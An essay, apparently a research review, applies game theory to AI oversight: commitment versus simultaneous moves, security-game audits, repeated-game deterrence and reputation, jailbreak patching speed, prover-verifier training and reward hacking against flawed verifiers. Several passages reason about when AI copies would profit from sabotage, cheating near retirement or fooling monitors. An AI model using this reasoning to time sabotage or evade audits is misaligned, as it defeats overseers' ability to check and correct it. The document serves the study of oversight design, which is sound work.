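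To get the benefit of the theorem, the developer has to deploy several networks and secretly pick one at random for each input. This is possible but takes much more computation. On CIFAR-10, Meunier and colleagues found that training a mixture of two networks took about four times as long as ordinary adversarial training, and a mixture of four took about twelve times as long. Accuracy under attack rose by a little over one percentage point. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Optimal Randomized Strategies in Adversarial Example Game*, propose a method that needs less computation and prove that an idealised version, running in continuous time, converges to the equilibrium. The practical version keeps a fixed number of networks and adjusts the probability of picking each one, so it can only approximate that result.

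The other way to close the gap is to find a better deterministic classifier. In the example with points at −1, 0 and +1, a classifier that calls everything "minus" misclassifies half the points wherever the attacker moves them, while the coin toss misclassifies three quarters. The mixture helped only because the developer was confined to two poor classifiers. In *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification*, Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues (2023) work out when a mixture beats every classifier in the set it draws on, and when a deterministic classifier from a larger set does just as well. *Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) gives a method for classifiers that add random noise to each input as a defence. A developer can fix enough of the noise in advance to get a deterministic classifier whose loss under attack is, with high probability, closely related to that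 of the random one.

Most of these results are for two labels. With more than two, randomisation can be crucial to robustness, according to Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues (2025) in *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification*. The results for two labels may therefore not carry over to language models, which choose among a vast number of possible replies. But the measured gains from randomisation are small or disputed even for images, and a mixture of weak networks is still weak. Most attacks may still work after a developer removes the disadvantage of moving first.

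### When the payoffs are not opposed

The minimax theorem does not apply to airport police and an attacker, because their goals are not exactly opposed. But Korzhyk and colleagues found that much of the theorem still holds in security games like this one, in which a defender has a fixed number of patrols and an attacker picks one target. The only restriction on the payoffs is that, whichever target the attacker picks, the defender is better off if it is covered and the attacker is better off if it isn't.

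In such a game, the defender's equilibrium strategies are exactly those that minimise the attacker's best available payoff. To prove this, Korzhyk and colleagues replace the defender's payoffs with the negatives of the attacker's, which makes the game zero-sum. The value to the defender of patrolling a target is the probability that it is attacked multiplied by how much the patrol would help if it were. Any attack pattern in the original game can therefore be rescaled into one that gives the defender the same preferences between patrols in the zero-sum game, so the defender's equilibrium strategies are the same in both games. These strategies are also interchangeable, meaning that any of them forms an equilibrium with any of the attacker's equilibrium strategies, so the defender can safely choose any of them.

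Korzhyk and colleagues' main result is that every optimal strategy for a defender who commits first is also a Nash equilibrium strategy of the simultaneous game, provided that a patrol able to cover a certain set of targets can also cover any part of that set. The defender can therefore use such a strategy without knowing whether anyone is watching. The argument is that the best commitment must leave the attacker with the minimum. If it left the attacker with more, the defender could cover all the attacker's favourite targets slightly more, by the right amounts to keep them the favourites, and would be better off wherever the attack came. The assumption about patrols is needed because the defender must be able to fine-tune the coverage of each target.

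The organisation that reviewed either medical or coding tasks was playing a security game. Against the attacker who prefers coding, its best commitment was to review medicine on slightly more than 25 days in 100. In the equilibrium of the simultaneous game, it reviews medicine on exactly 25. The order of moves therefore barely changes what the defender should do in this game, although it has a large effect on how well the defender does.

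The result for an attacker who isn't watching also assumes that the attacker plays an equilibrium strategy, which requires knowing the defender's payoffs, whereas an attacker who has seen the schedule only has to respond to it. Korzhyk and colleagues concede that this assumption is hard to justify in practice.

The assumption about patrols holds at Los Angeles International Airport, where each patrol covers one target at a time, but not for US air marshals, who have to fly complete round trips. Korzhyk and colleagues give an example with four targets in which a single patrol must cover either the first two or the last two. The defender much prefers an attack on the first target to one on the second. If the defender commits to patrolling the first pair only half the time, the first target becomes just attractive enough to draw the attack, and the defender gets a payoff of 9.5. In the simultaneous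 game, the last two targets never attract the attacker, so the defender always patrols the first pair, the attacker strikes the second target, and the defender gets −2.

To find out how often this happens, Korzhyk and colleagues generated 1,000 random games with ten targets for each combination of settings. In each game they computed an optimal commitment and then checked whether any attacker strategy would form an equilibrium with it. When each patrol covered one target and the attacker struck once, the commitment was always an equilibrium strategy, as it must be under the theorem. When each patrol covered two or three targets, the commitment failed this test in fewer than 6% of games, and the failures disappeared as the number of available patrol routes grew. The assumption about patrols therefore seems to matter less than the theorem alone suggests, though real payoffs may not resemble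 random ones.

### Several attacks at once

The picture changed when the attacker could strike two or three targets at the same time. The optimal commitment then often failed to be an equilibrium strategy, over a wide range of settings and even when each patrol could cover any single target. One of the examples in the same work shows why. The defender can cover one target of three, with these payoffs:

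| | Target 1 | Target 2 or 3 |
|---|---|---|
| **Defender, if the target is covered** | −10 | 0 |
| **Defender, if it is not** | −11 | −3 |
| **Attacker, if the target is covered** | 1 | 0 |
| **Attacker, if it is not** | 3 | 2 |

An attack on target 1 is disastrous, and a patrol barely reduces the damage. If the attacker can strike only once, the defender should cover target 1 two thirds of the time and each of the other targets one sixth of the time, whoever moves first.

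If the attacker can strike twice and sees the schedule, the same coverage, shifted very slightly towards target 1, leads the attacker to strike targets 2 and 3. The defender loses about 5. If the attacker cannot see the schedule, covering target 1 can't deter an attack there. A patrol at target 1 saves the defender 1 if that target is attacked, while a patrol at target 2 or 3 saves 3 if its target is attacked, and at least one of those two is attacked at least half the time. So the defender never covers target 1, the attacker always strikes it and one of the others, and the defender loses 12.5.

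In this example, a defender who is unsure about being watched does better with the deterrent schedule if there is even a 5% chance that the attacker is watching. That schedule raises the defender's loss from 12.5 to 12.83 against an attacker who has not seen it and strikes as in the simultaneous equilibrium, but lowers the loss by 7.5 against one who has seen it. Other payoffs could easily favour the opposite choice. Korzhyk and colleagues propose modelling the doubt as a probability that the attacker observes the schedule, and note that the best strategy may then match neither the optimal commitment nor the simultaneous equilibrium.

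An AI system running in many copies resembles the attacker who can strike several targets. The copies share weights and so follow a single strategy, but they may be working on thousands of tasks at once, and a strategy that includes sabotage could call for it in several of them. An overseer who spreads a fixed number of audits over those tasks can't assume that the same schedule is right whether or not the system knows the audit rates. If an audit would detect the worst possible failure but barely repair it, auditing for it makes sense mainly as a deterrent, which works only if the system knows about the audits. The comparison is limited because Korzhyk and colleagues add up the damage from all the attacks, whereas an overseer who catches one copy may be able to shut down the rest before they act.

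### Which way the difference goes

When the equality fails, the player who moves first may be worse off or better off, depending on the reason.

In a zero-sum game without randomisation, moving first can hurt a player but never help. An overseer is in this position if their checks follow a fixed rule that the other side can learn, or if they randomise but let the result of the draw leak.

Committing first can help when the payoffs are not opposed, as it did in the audit game. That game isn't a security game, because every audit subtracted from the overseer's payoff, even when it worked. A team with a fixed number of reviewers to assign is closer to the setting Korzhyk and colleagues studied than a team deciding how many reviewers to pay for. Monitoring AI models often involves both decisions, along with false alarms that lower the overseer's payoff without raising the model's.

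Limits on computation or on the available strategies can hurt or help whoever moves first. If the developer can train only networks of a fixed size, the mixtures that would close the gap may be out of reach, and moving first is a disadvantage again. But the inequality at the start assumed that whoever moves second finds a best response. Meunier and colleagues note that finding the worst alteration of the data is usually NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently in every case. A follower who can't find the best response may do worse than the value of the game, to the leader's benefit. Ciphers depend on this, and so do some guarantees for debate between AI systems. The leader loses that benefit if the follower gets a faster computer or a better search method.

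## The case for a repeated game

A developer that runs a model on its own servers can change the safeguards after somebody gets past them, and the attacker can then look for another way in. People who see oversight as a repeated game think that asking who moved first leaves out most of this exchange. Attackers come back, developers patch the safeguards, and new models eventually replace old ones, so no single move settles the outcome.

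Anthropic took roughly this position on June 12, 2026, when a US government order led it to withdraw Fable 5. The company wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that it suspects no developer can currently make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks, and that it expects someone will eventually find a universal one. It therefore tried to make jailbreaks narrow or hard to produce, and to detect and stop successful ones quickly. It also keeps customers' data for 30 days to study attacks, a policy it admits is unpopular. In *State of Jailbreaks* (2025), Xander Davies of AISI describes attackers and defenders as evolving together.

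*The Oversight Game* (2025) presents a mathematical version of the idea. In each round, an AI agent either acts or asks, and a human overseer either trusts it or steps in. Their choices affect the situation they face next. They choose at the same time, so neither moves first within a round.

In a repeated game, players can punish or reward each other for earlier moves, but this works only if the target can be identified and has something to lose. Players can also learn and adapt, which works against any opponent.

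### Punishment and reward over time

Suppose a player can gain *g* by cheating once but will then lose *v* in every later round, because the other side stops cooperating. The discount factor *d*, a number between 0 and 1, is the value today of one unit of payoff in the next round. The player's total loss is

*v*(*d* + *d*² + *d*³ + …) = *v* · *d*/(1 − *d*),

so cheating is not worth it if

*g* ≤ *v* · *d*/(1 − *d*).

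If *g* is 10 and *v* is 1, then *d*/(1 − *d*) must be at least 10, so *d* must be at least 10/11, or about 0.91.

The discount factor *d* covers both impatience and the chance that the game ends. A perfectly patient player who faces a 1 in 11 chance of the game ending after each round has a *d* of 10/11. That player will play ten more rounds on average, and losing 1 in each exactly cancels the gain of 10.

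This assumes that the punishment lasts forever and that the overseer notices all cheating. If the punishment lasts 20 rounds, *d* must be at least about 0.93. If it lasts fewer than ten, no discount factor is high enough. If the overseer notices only half of all cheating, *d* must be at least 20/21.

The same condition determines when an overseer can be trusted to keep auditing. In the audit game, an overseer whose audits keep the column player working can gain 1 by skipping an audit. If the column player finds out and shirks from then on, the overseer loses 1 in every later round. An overseer with a *d* of at least one half will therefore keep auditing without a binding commitment.

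Whether cooperation lasts also depends on how harshly players punish defection. Garrido-Merchán works through the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. When both players respond to a single defection by defecting forever, cooperation can last if *d* is at least one half. When they copy each other's last move instead, *d* must be at least two thirds, because otherwise a player can profit by alternating between defection and cooperation.

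The folk theorem generalises these examples. If the players are patient enough and can see each other's moves, then under mild conditions some subgame-perfect equilibrium produces any combination of average payoffs that they could achieve together and that gives each player more than the others could limit them to. In the prisoner's dilemma, these combinations include 3 each, but also about 4.3 for one player and 1.01 for the other. Defecting in every round is still an equilibrium.

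The theorem therefore shows only that cooperation can last. Rasmusen (2005), in *Reputation and Repeated Games with Symmetric Information*, concludes that it is meaningless to say that a particular behaviour arises in a subgame-perfect equilibrium of an infinitely repeated game, because almost any behaviour does. Anyone who expects repetition to keep an AI system honest has to explain why the players would settle on an honest equilibrium rather than a worse one.

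### A known last round

Cooperation can collapse if everyone knows when the game will end. Rasmusen explains this with Reinhard Selten's example of a chain store that has branches in 20 towns and faces a possible competitor in each, one after another. Fighting a competitor costs the chain more than sharing the market, but it might scare off the next one. In the last town there is no next competitor, so the chain would share the market, and the competitor enters. Fighting in the 19th town cannot change what happens in the 20th, so the chain would share the market in the 19th too, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier town.

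The audit game unravels in the same way. In the last round the overseer gains nothing by auditing, so the AI shirks regardless of what happened before. An audit in the second-to-last round therefore can't influence what the AI does in the last one, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

Uncertainty about when the game will end doesn't help if it must stop before a fixed date, because the time remaining shrinks to nothing and the argument still applies. Rasmusen contrasts this case with a game that has a constant chance of stopping after each round. Uncertainty helps there because the future looks the same however long the game has lasted.

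Real players may cooperate at first even when theory predicts that a known end will make them defect throughout. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) cites experiments on the repeated prisoner's dilemma in which cooperation starts high and breaks down as the known end approaches. In its own tests, language models kept cooperating at average rates of 0.89 to 0.95 through round 15. But the models were not told when the game would end, and the paper's second version withdraws a comparison with the theory for a known end. The tests are therefore weak evidence of how a model would behave if it knew it was in the last round.

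### Reputation in place of commitment

An overseer who cannot make a binding commitment may be able to build a reputation instead. In *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player*, Levine and Fudenberg (1989) study a long-lived player who meets a series of opponents, each of whom plays once but has seen all earlier play. The opponents think there is some chance, however small, that the long-lived player always plays the pure strategy that a player in that position would most like to commit to. Levine and Fudenberg prove that in every Nash equilibrium, a sufficiently patient long-lived player gets a payoff at least close to the payoff from actual commitment.

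*Reputation* (Manea, 2016) sets out the proof, which is easy to follow in the audit game. A column player works if it thinks the chance of an audit is above 50%. Suppose column players initially see a 1% chance that this overseer always audits, and the overseer does audit in every round. Each time they put the chance of an audit at 50% or less and then see one, the probability they give to "always audits" at least doubles. Six doublings take it from 1% to 64%, and a seventh would take it past 100%, so this can happen in at most six rounds. The column player works in all the remaining rounds.

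At worst, those six rounds come first, and the overseer gets 0 in each of them and 2 in every later round. With a *d* of 0.99, the overseer's average payoff is at least 1.88. With a *d* of 0.9, the guarantee is only 1.06, barely more than the 1 it would get from the simultaneous game. So a small doubt about the overseer's type removes the bad equilibria that the folk theorem allows, but only if the overseer cares about the long run.

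Reputation is still an imperfect substitute for commitment. The guarantee approaches only 2, the value of the best pure commitment, while a secret mixture can give 2.5. Column players must also be able to observe earlier audits. Levine and Fudenberg add that the result needs adjusting when the players do not move simultaneously, because opponents may be unable to tell some strategies apart. For example, a developer might threaten to withdraw a model at the first sign of sabotage. Until sabotage occurs, opponents cannot observe whether the developer would follow through, so a reputation for routine audits is easier to build than one for carrying out this threat.

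### The slower side leads

Repetition can also change who effectively leads. In *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?*, Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues (2021) study people who adjust their behaviour to get a better result from an algorithm, as when loan applicants open extra credit cards to raise their credit scores. Zrnic and colleagues argue that the order of moves depends on how quickly each side adapts, whereas earlier work treated the algorithm's owner as the leader.

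The running example is a spam filter. If the filter stays in place for months, spammers can tailor their emails to it, so the owner leads. If the owner retrains it every couple of hours and spammers change their emails once a week, the filter soon adapts to each new batch. The spammers then do best by choosing emails that will still get through after retraining, so they lead. A slow player is effectively committed, because its choice stays fixed long enough for the other side to find a best response.

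In the formal model, the faster side makes many updates for each update by the slower side. Zrnic and colleagues prove that, as this ratio grows, play approaches the leader-follower equilibrium with the slower side as leader. The proof assumes that both sides learn reasonably well and that the payoffs are well behaved. It also requires a large difference in speed, so it does not cover cases where the two sides adapt at similar rates.

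Both sides may prefer the algorithm's owner to follow. In one of the paper's examples, people can shift their data to raise the score that the owner predicts from it. With numbers chosen for simplicity, if the owner leads, people shift their data by the maximum of 2, which raises their scores by 0.4, and the owner's loss is 0.4. If the people lead, they shift their data by only 1, because a larger shift would make the owner rely less on the data. Their scores then rise by 0.5, and the owner's loss falls to 0.25.

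This benefit may not carry over to jailbreaks. The people in the example act as a group, whereas one attacker among thousands has little reason to hold back for the sake of the rest. The model's payoffs also come mainly after the faster side has caught up. If a spam filter catches up in two hours, spammers benefit for only about 1% of the week. But someone who wants instructions for a chemical weapon may need only one success in those two hours.

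### How fast developers patch

Some parts of a hosted system, which runs on the developer's servers, can change faster than others. Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) point out in *JailbreaksOverTime* that retraining a leading model is slow and expensive, so its safety training is often months behind the latest jailbreaks. A separate detector that screens prompts is much quicker to update.

To measure how much updating helps, they assembled 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests from February to December 2023. A detector trained only on the first month missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. A detector that retrained every week on its own labels, with no human labels after the first month, missed 0.3% over the whole period and raised false alarms on 0.1% of harmless requests.

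Retraining of this kind works as long as new jailbreaks resemble old ones. To catch unfamiliar ones, Piet and colleagues built a second detector that combines a suspected jailbreak with known harmful questions and checks whether the model answers. It missed more attacks and raised more false alarms than the retrained detector, but it caught some attacks that the retrained detector did not. The researchers assume that attackers do not adapt to the detector, so the study measures how fast the jailbreaks in common use changed in 2023, and a determined attacker could change theirs much faster.

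Within 18 days of withdrawing Fable 5, Anthropic had a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Nobody could use the technique on the model in the meantime. But the new classifier also blocks harmless coding requests more often.

New attacks take skilled people hours rather than weeks, at least on some models. Davies says AISI's fortyfold increase in effort was from 10 minutes to 7 hours. FAR.AI's toolkit found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026, yet Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, mention one that got the model to help with cyberattacks.

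Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it, but finding out often takes longer than the fix. Many developers have no official channel for reporting jailbreaks. Others have one, but their confidentiality agreements can stop researchers from warning other companies. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed what is now SpaceXAI about a universal jailbreak that produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and got only an automated reply. The public cannot see how quickly developers respond, so Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent body to publish how long each fix takes.

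On this evidence, a developer who updates its detector frequently may well move faster than people who copy jailbreaks from the internet. But if an expert needs only hours to find a new jailbreak and the developer needs days or weeks to respond, the developer is still the leader against that expert while each version lasts.

The ability to change a model also makes it harder for the developer to commit. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut the model's blocks on biology requests by about 85% in August 2026 to reduce false alarms. Nine days earlier, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* had published its result for Fable 5, which covered biological attacks. A developer can therefore loosen a hosted model's safeguards after a test, as well as tighten them. In this case the change may have made little difference to safety, because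 Anthropic still blocked sensitive areas such as virology and toxicology.

### Weights that nobody can recall

A developer can't patch a model after publishing its weights. OpenAI's *gpt-oss model card* explains that determined attackers could retrain such a model to remove its refusals, and that OpenAI could not then add protections or withdraw access. The Centre for Future Generations' *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* reports that thousands of versions of advanced models are already online with their safeguards deliberately removed. According to Davies, open-weight models are 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones.

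Publishing weights is a binding commitment, and attackers can make any number of attempts on a model that never changes. The developer can use what it learns in the next model, but people can keep using the old one. For each released model, the developer moves first and has to rely on the worst-case guarantee.

### When one failure ends the game

Deterrence depends on a later round. If a successful attack would leave the overseer unable to respond, the attacker has no punishment to fear and the overseer has no chance to learn from the mistake.

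Making an attack unprofitable is also a weaker goal than making it fail. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) quantifies the difference for countries that agree to restrain AI development, where one might secretly break out. If a breakout takes 12 months, inspections that would detect it at a rate of 0.032 findings a month are just enough to make it unprofitable, but an attempt would still succeed 68% of the time. Cutting that to 5% would take about 0.25 findings a month, nearly eight times as many.

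Defenders of the repeated-game view can reply that most attempts at a catastrophe would probably fail, and that a failed attempt does leave later rounds. Suppose an attempt succeeds with probability *s*, in which case the attacker gains *G* and the game ends. Otherwise the overseer notices and the attacker loses *v* in every later round. The attempt is not worth making if

*s* · *G* ≤ (1 − *s*) · *v* · *d*/(1 − *d*).

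With *v* at 1 and *d* at 10/11, as before, an attacker who succeeds half the time is deterred from prizes worth up to 10, and one who succeeds one time in a hundred is deterred from prizes worth up to 990. A strong defence thus lets the same threat of punishment deter attackers from much larger prizes. But the reply fails for attackers who have nothing to lose or who misjudge their chances. Against them, only the probability of success matters. If a single success would be catastrophic, the developer needs a good worst case before the first round.

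### Copies without memory

A copy of a model may start each task with no record of earlier ones, so it cannot respond to what happened in them. Garrido-Merchán notes that in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, players who ignore history can sustain only mutual defection, while a single bit of memory is enough to sustain cooperation. Cooperation between AI systems in an experiment may therefore depend as much on their memory as on how they were trained.

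The developer does remember, however, and can use its records in training the next model. Levine and Fudenberg's result also applies to opponents who play only once, much like a copy that performs one task and stops. Such a copy works because it expects an audit of that task, so no threat of later punishment is needed.

A copy of a model can respond to the overseer's reputation only if it knows about past audits, from its training or its instructions. Punishment is even harder to apply, because it affects the copy's choice only if the copy gives weight to what happens to other copies or to later models. When a developer retrains a model after misconduct, the successor may behave better even though the prospect of retraining did not deter the original.

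### Models due for replacement

A model close to retirement can be punished for only a few rounds. In the example where cheating brings a single gain of 10 and then a loss of 1 per round, a player with fewer than ten rounds left does better by cheating, however patient it is. Keeping the retirement date secret only partly helps, because if the model can be sure of being replaced before a certain date, the game still has a last possible round and the chain-store argument applies.

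But the overseer usually outlasts the model. The chain store stopped fighting because no competitors remained, whereas a developer that will oversee the next model still has a reputation to protect. Auditing the old model in its final week can therefore be worthwhile. A model that expects those audits still does better by working, provided that it is penalised in the same round if caught.

This reply moves the short-horizon problem to the developer. A company that expects to shut down, or that cares mainly about the next product launch, has a low discount factor, and even at a discount factor of 0.9, a reputation for auditing guaranteed hardly more than never auditing.

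## Provers and verifiers: which of eight orders give reliable checking

Prover-verifier training is a good test of these views because Anil and colleagues examined every order in which the two players could commit to see which ones lead to reliable checking.

In their game, each problem has a yes-or-no answer, and the untrusted prover always argues for "yes". It reads the problem *x* and sends one message *z*. The verifier reads the message and whatever it can of the problem, and gives a probability to each answer. Write *p*(*y* | *x*, *z*) for the probability it gives to the right answer *y*. The two losses, averaged over problems, are

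verifier's loss = E[ −log *p*(*y* | *x*, *z*) ],

prover's loss = E[ −log *p*(yes | *x*, *z*) ].

The prover and verifier have identical losses on problems where the correct answer is "yes", so both gain from cooperating, but they are opposed on all other problems. The game as a whole is therefore not zero-sum, and the minimax theorem does not apply.

A protocol is complete if some prover can get the verifier to say "yes" whenever that is right, and sound if no prover can get it to say "yes" when that is wrong. Below, "reliable" describes a protocol with both properties.

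### The eight orders

Anil and colleagues also vary when the players learn which problem they face. With two players and one problem, there are six possible sequences, plus two more in which the players commit at the same time.

| Order | Are reliable protocols equilibria? | Is every equilibrium reliable? | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier, prover, problem | Yes | Yes | Nothing |
| Verifier, problem, prover | Yes | Yes | Nothing |
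| Both at once, then problem | Yes | No | The verifier may ignore the prover |
| Prover, verifier, problem | No | No | The prover sends nothing informative |
| Prover, problem, verifier | No | No | The verifier already knows the problem |
| Problem, then both at once | No | No | The verifier already knows the problem |
| Problem, verifier, prover | No | No | The verifier already knows the problem |
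| Problem, prover, verifier | No | No | The verifier already knows the problem |

An equilibrium guarantees reliable checking only if the verifier commits to a strategy before it sees the problem and before the prover commits to one. It makes no difference whether the prover commits before or after seeing the problem.

Half the orders fail because the verifier picks its weights after the problem and its answer are known. It can then reach zero loss with weights that always output that answer, without learning to check anything. Developers normally avoid this by training one verifier on many problems and then using it on new ones.

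A verifier that leads will choose a reliable rule if it has one available. If it commits to a rule that some prover can fool, or that rejects a true claim whatever the prover sends, the prover's best response leaves it with a positive loss. A reliable rule brings the loss to zero, because the prover's best response is then to send a valid proof whenever there is one. Anil and colleagues assume that the verifier has a reliable rule available. Whether a given network can represent such a rule for a given task is a separate question.

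### Why the prover should not lead

Suppose that half the problems have the answer "yes" and that the verifier cannot tell which without help. If the prover commits first to sending the same message every time, the verifier's best response is to give each answer a probability of one half. The prover's loss is then log 2, or about 0.69, on every problem. (The paper prints this as 1, which is the same quantity in bits.)

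If the prover instead commits to sending a valid proof whenever one exists, the verifier can answer "yes" to every proof and "no" with certainty to everything else. The prover's loss is then zero on half the problems and infinite (−log 0) on the other half. Partial honesty doesn't help either. If the prover proves only half of the true claims, the verifier gives each unproved claim a one-third probability of being true, and the prover's average loss is 0.82.

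Half the answers are "yes", so a verifier that responds optimally gives "yes" a probability of one half on average, however the prover behaves. Because the prover's loss is logarithmic, it loses more when this probability falls than it gains when the probability rises by the same amount, so it does best if the probability stays at one half. If its loss depended only on the average probability, the prover would be indifferent and would still have no incentive to be informative.

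An infinite loss makes the comparison with other orders awkward, because a perfectly confident verifier would leave the prover with an infinite average loss whatever it did. In training, Anil and colleagues keep the verifier slightly short of certainty. If its probabilities have to stay between 1% and 99%, the prover's average loss is:

| Prover's strategy | Verifier has already committed to accepting only valid proofs | Verifier responds to the prover's strategy |
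|---|---|---|
| Send a proof whenever there is one | 2.31 | 2.31 |
| Always send the same message | 4.61 | 0.69 |

Sending proofs halves the prover's loss if the verifier's rule is fixed, but more than triples it if the verifier will adapt. As in the audit game, the overseer does better when it can't change its rule.

If the prover and verifier commit to their strategies at the same time, a reliable protocol is a Nash equilibrium, but so is a useless one in which the prover always sends the same message and the verifier always answers one half. The verifier has no reason to read messages that carry no information, and the prover has no reason to put information into messages the verifier ignores. Neither can escape this equilibrium by changing strategy alone, but a verifier that commits first can avoid it, because the prover will respond to whatever rule the verifier adopts.

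### What training finds

Anil and colleagues also prove results about gradient descent, the usual way to train networks in small steps, on a toy task. The prover sees a single bit and tries to convince the verifier that it is 1. The prover can send one particular message only when the bit is 1, so that message works as a proof. If each player's update treats the other's current strategy as fixed, training reaches the reliable protocol. If the prover leads, it ends up sending only uninformative messages.

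In both proofs the verifier adapts much faster than the prover, but the proofs differ in whether the prover's update takes the verifier's response into account. Being slower therefore isn't enough to make the prover a leader in the harmful sense. Its updates must also reflect how the verifier will adapt, in which case the prover would do better to send nothing useful. Training the prover against a snapshot of the verifier leaves that adaptation out.

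Anil and colleagues looked for Nash equilibria in their neural network experiments by updating the two players in turn, because working out how a follower would respond to each change in the leader's weights took too much computation. Training could still settle into the equilibrium in which the verifier ignores the prover. One precaution was to train the prover on the task beforehand, so that even its first messages carried some information.

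Anil and colleagues froze the trained verifier and attacked it in two ways, by training the prover further and by optimising the messages directly. High accuracy during training would have been weak evidence that the verifier was reliable, since it might have learned a telltale pattern in that particular prover's messages. Because the verifier is frozen, it moves first in this test, although it did not in training.

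On the single-bit task, the frozen verifier accepted every true claim and rejected every false one under both attacks. On the task of finding a blue plus sign it did the same against the retrained prover, and rejected 99% of false claims when the messages were optimised directly. Verifiers trained with a fully cooperative prover accepted everything, true or false. (The paper's tables call these figures precision, but a verifier that accepts everything has a precision of 50% on balanced data, so the zeros in the tables must be the share of false claims rejected.)

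The verifier's performance kept fluctuating during training, so the plus-sign result comes from the point where it scored best in the best of four runs. This shows that training can produce a nearly sound verifier at some point, but not that training settles on one.

### School mathematics

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI applied the game to language models in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024). Their verifier judges written solutions to grade-school mathematics problems, and a single prover model plays two roles, helpful and sneaky. Training rewards the helpful role for correct solutions that the verifier scores highly, and the sneaky role for incorrect solutions that it scores highly.

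Kirchner and colleagues prove that a verifier-leading equilibrium is necessary and sufficient for completeness and soundness in this game too, under looser conditions on the losses than the original theorem's. Completeness here also requires the helpful prover's solutions to be correct. The proof allows the prover to be any deterministic function from problems to solutions, which real language models are not. It also assumes that the verifier can reach zero loss.

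In each round of training, the researchers trained a fresh verifier on solutions from earlier provers, froze it, and then trained a fresh prover against it. The verifier therefore committed first within each round, but its training did not account for how the next prover would respond. In this respect, the procedure is more like a developer patching a safeguard after each attack than like the game in the theorem.

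The verifiers became harder to fool over successive rounds. Kirchner and colleagues tested them with three attacks by separately trained sneaky provers. When the verifier had a hundredth of the prover's computing power in initial training, no attack succeeded within 8,000 steps after the first round. When it had a thousandth, two of the three attacks kept succeeding until round four. Training was unstable when the verifier had only a ten-thousandth, and a verifier as large as the prover did not become more robust, though poorly chosen training settings may explain both failures.

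People benefited as well. Contractors had 45 seconds to judge each solution. As training went on, they got worse at judging solutions from a model trained only to be correct, while the helpful prover's solutions stayed as easy to judge as those of the model it started from. But the helpful prover solved fewer problems, about 60% against 80% for the model trained only to be correct. Kirchner and colleagues call this gap a legibility tax.

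Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, attribute much of the legibility tax to asking one model both to find the answer and to make it checkable. They first train a solver for accuracy alone, then train a translator to rewrite its solutions in checkable form while keeping the answers. The translator keeps wrong answers too, and the verifier's job is to reject them. The verifier again leads in their theorem, which shows that a set of strategies is an equilibrium exactly when the translator keeps the solver's answers and the check is complete and sound.

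In Kim and Lee's test, the solver got 57.0% of problems right, the translator 56.9%, and a reproduction of the older method 22.3%. They suggest that the older method may have scored badly partly because it did not let the prover reason before writing its proof. The models were small and already old in 2026, and Kim and Lee did not test whether people found the translations easier to check.

### Average errors and worst cases

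Perfect verifiers are rare, and interactive proofs in computer science normally tolerate some error. In *Neural Interactive Proofs*, Hammond and Adam-Day (2024) call a protocol valid if the highest chance of rejecting a true claim and the highest chance of accepting a false one add up to less than 1. Any true claim is then more likely to pass than any false one. They argue that once verifiers can randomise and make mistakes, the equivalence that Anil and colleagues proved no longer holds, even when the verifier moves first.

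The example in their proof has a slip, since its prover could do better by changing one message, but a simpler example supports the same conclusion. Suppose 98% of claims are the true claim A, 1% are the true claim B and 1% are the false claim C. Whatever the prover sends, the verifier can only mix three rules: accept only A, accept only B, or accept everything. If it uses each rule equally often, it accepts either true claim two-thirds of the time and the false claim a third of the time, which is valid. But the rule that accepts only B rejects the most common claim, so the verifier's average loss is lowest if it drops that rule and tosses a coin between the other two. It then always accepts A, but it accepts B and C equally often, so it no longer separates the rare true claim from the false one.

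Hammond and Adam-Day fix the theorem by changing the losses. The verifier minimises *c* + *s* and the prover minimises *c* − *s*, where *c* is the highest chance of rejecting a true claim and *s* is the highest chance of accepting a false one. They prove that a protocol is valid if and only if it is an approximate verifier-leading equilibrium of this game. In the example, the verifier would now mix the rules for A and B evenly, so it would accept each true claim half the time and never accept C.

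The result extends to two provers that can agree on a plan in advance but cannot talk to each other while the verifier questions them. The verifier still leads, and its rule has to withstand any joint plan. Questioning two provers this way lets an idealised verifier check a much larger class of problems than questioning one, which is in turn more powerful than reading a single message.

Nobody can measure the worst case over all possible problems, and Hammond and Adam-Day trained on ordinary examples in their experiments. In one experiment, GPT-4o models argued over whether a program met its specification, and the smaller GPT-4o mini decided. The best protocols beat a verifier trained alone by around 11%. A change to the training method then made the lone verifier much more accurate, so some of the original gain probably came from a poorly trained baseline.

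### Committing to a bad rule

Most later work still has the verifier move first. In the idealised game of *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training* (2026), for instance, the model that writes the answer first commits to a threshold for accepting evidence, and the models that search for evidence respond. Finding a sound rule for the verifier to commit to is harder than choosing the order of moves.

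Garrido-Merchán describes ordinary training on human feedback as a leader-follower game, with the reward's designer as leader and the model in training as follower. Reward hacking, in which the model's measured reward rises while its real performance falls, is then the model's best response to the flawed reward the designer committed to. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) measures the damage by training a model with 4 billion parameters against verifiers with known defects while an exact verifier scores every output. The defective verifiers also moved first, and the model found their mistakes. One of them, which relied on an easier substitute for the real test, lowered the true reward in every repeat compared with training on the exact reward, and the drop was significant in most repeats.

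An off-the-shelf language model may not be a sound verifier either. *Trust but Verify* (2026) notes that a model working near the limit of its competence may reject good arguments and miss flaws in bad ones. The paper therefore makes no formal claim of completeness or soundness for its protocol.

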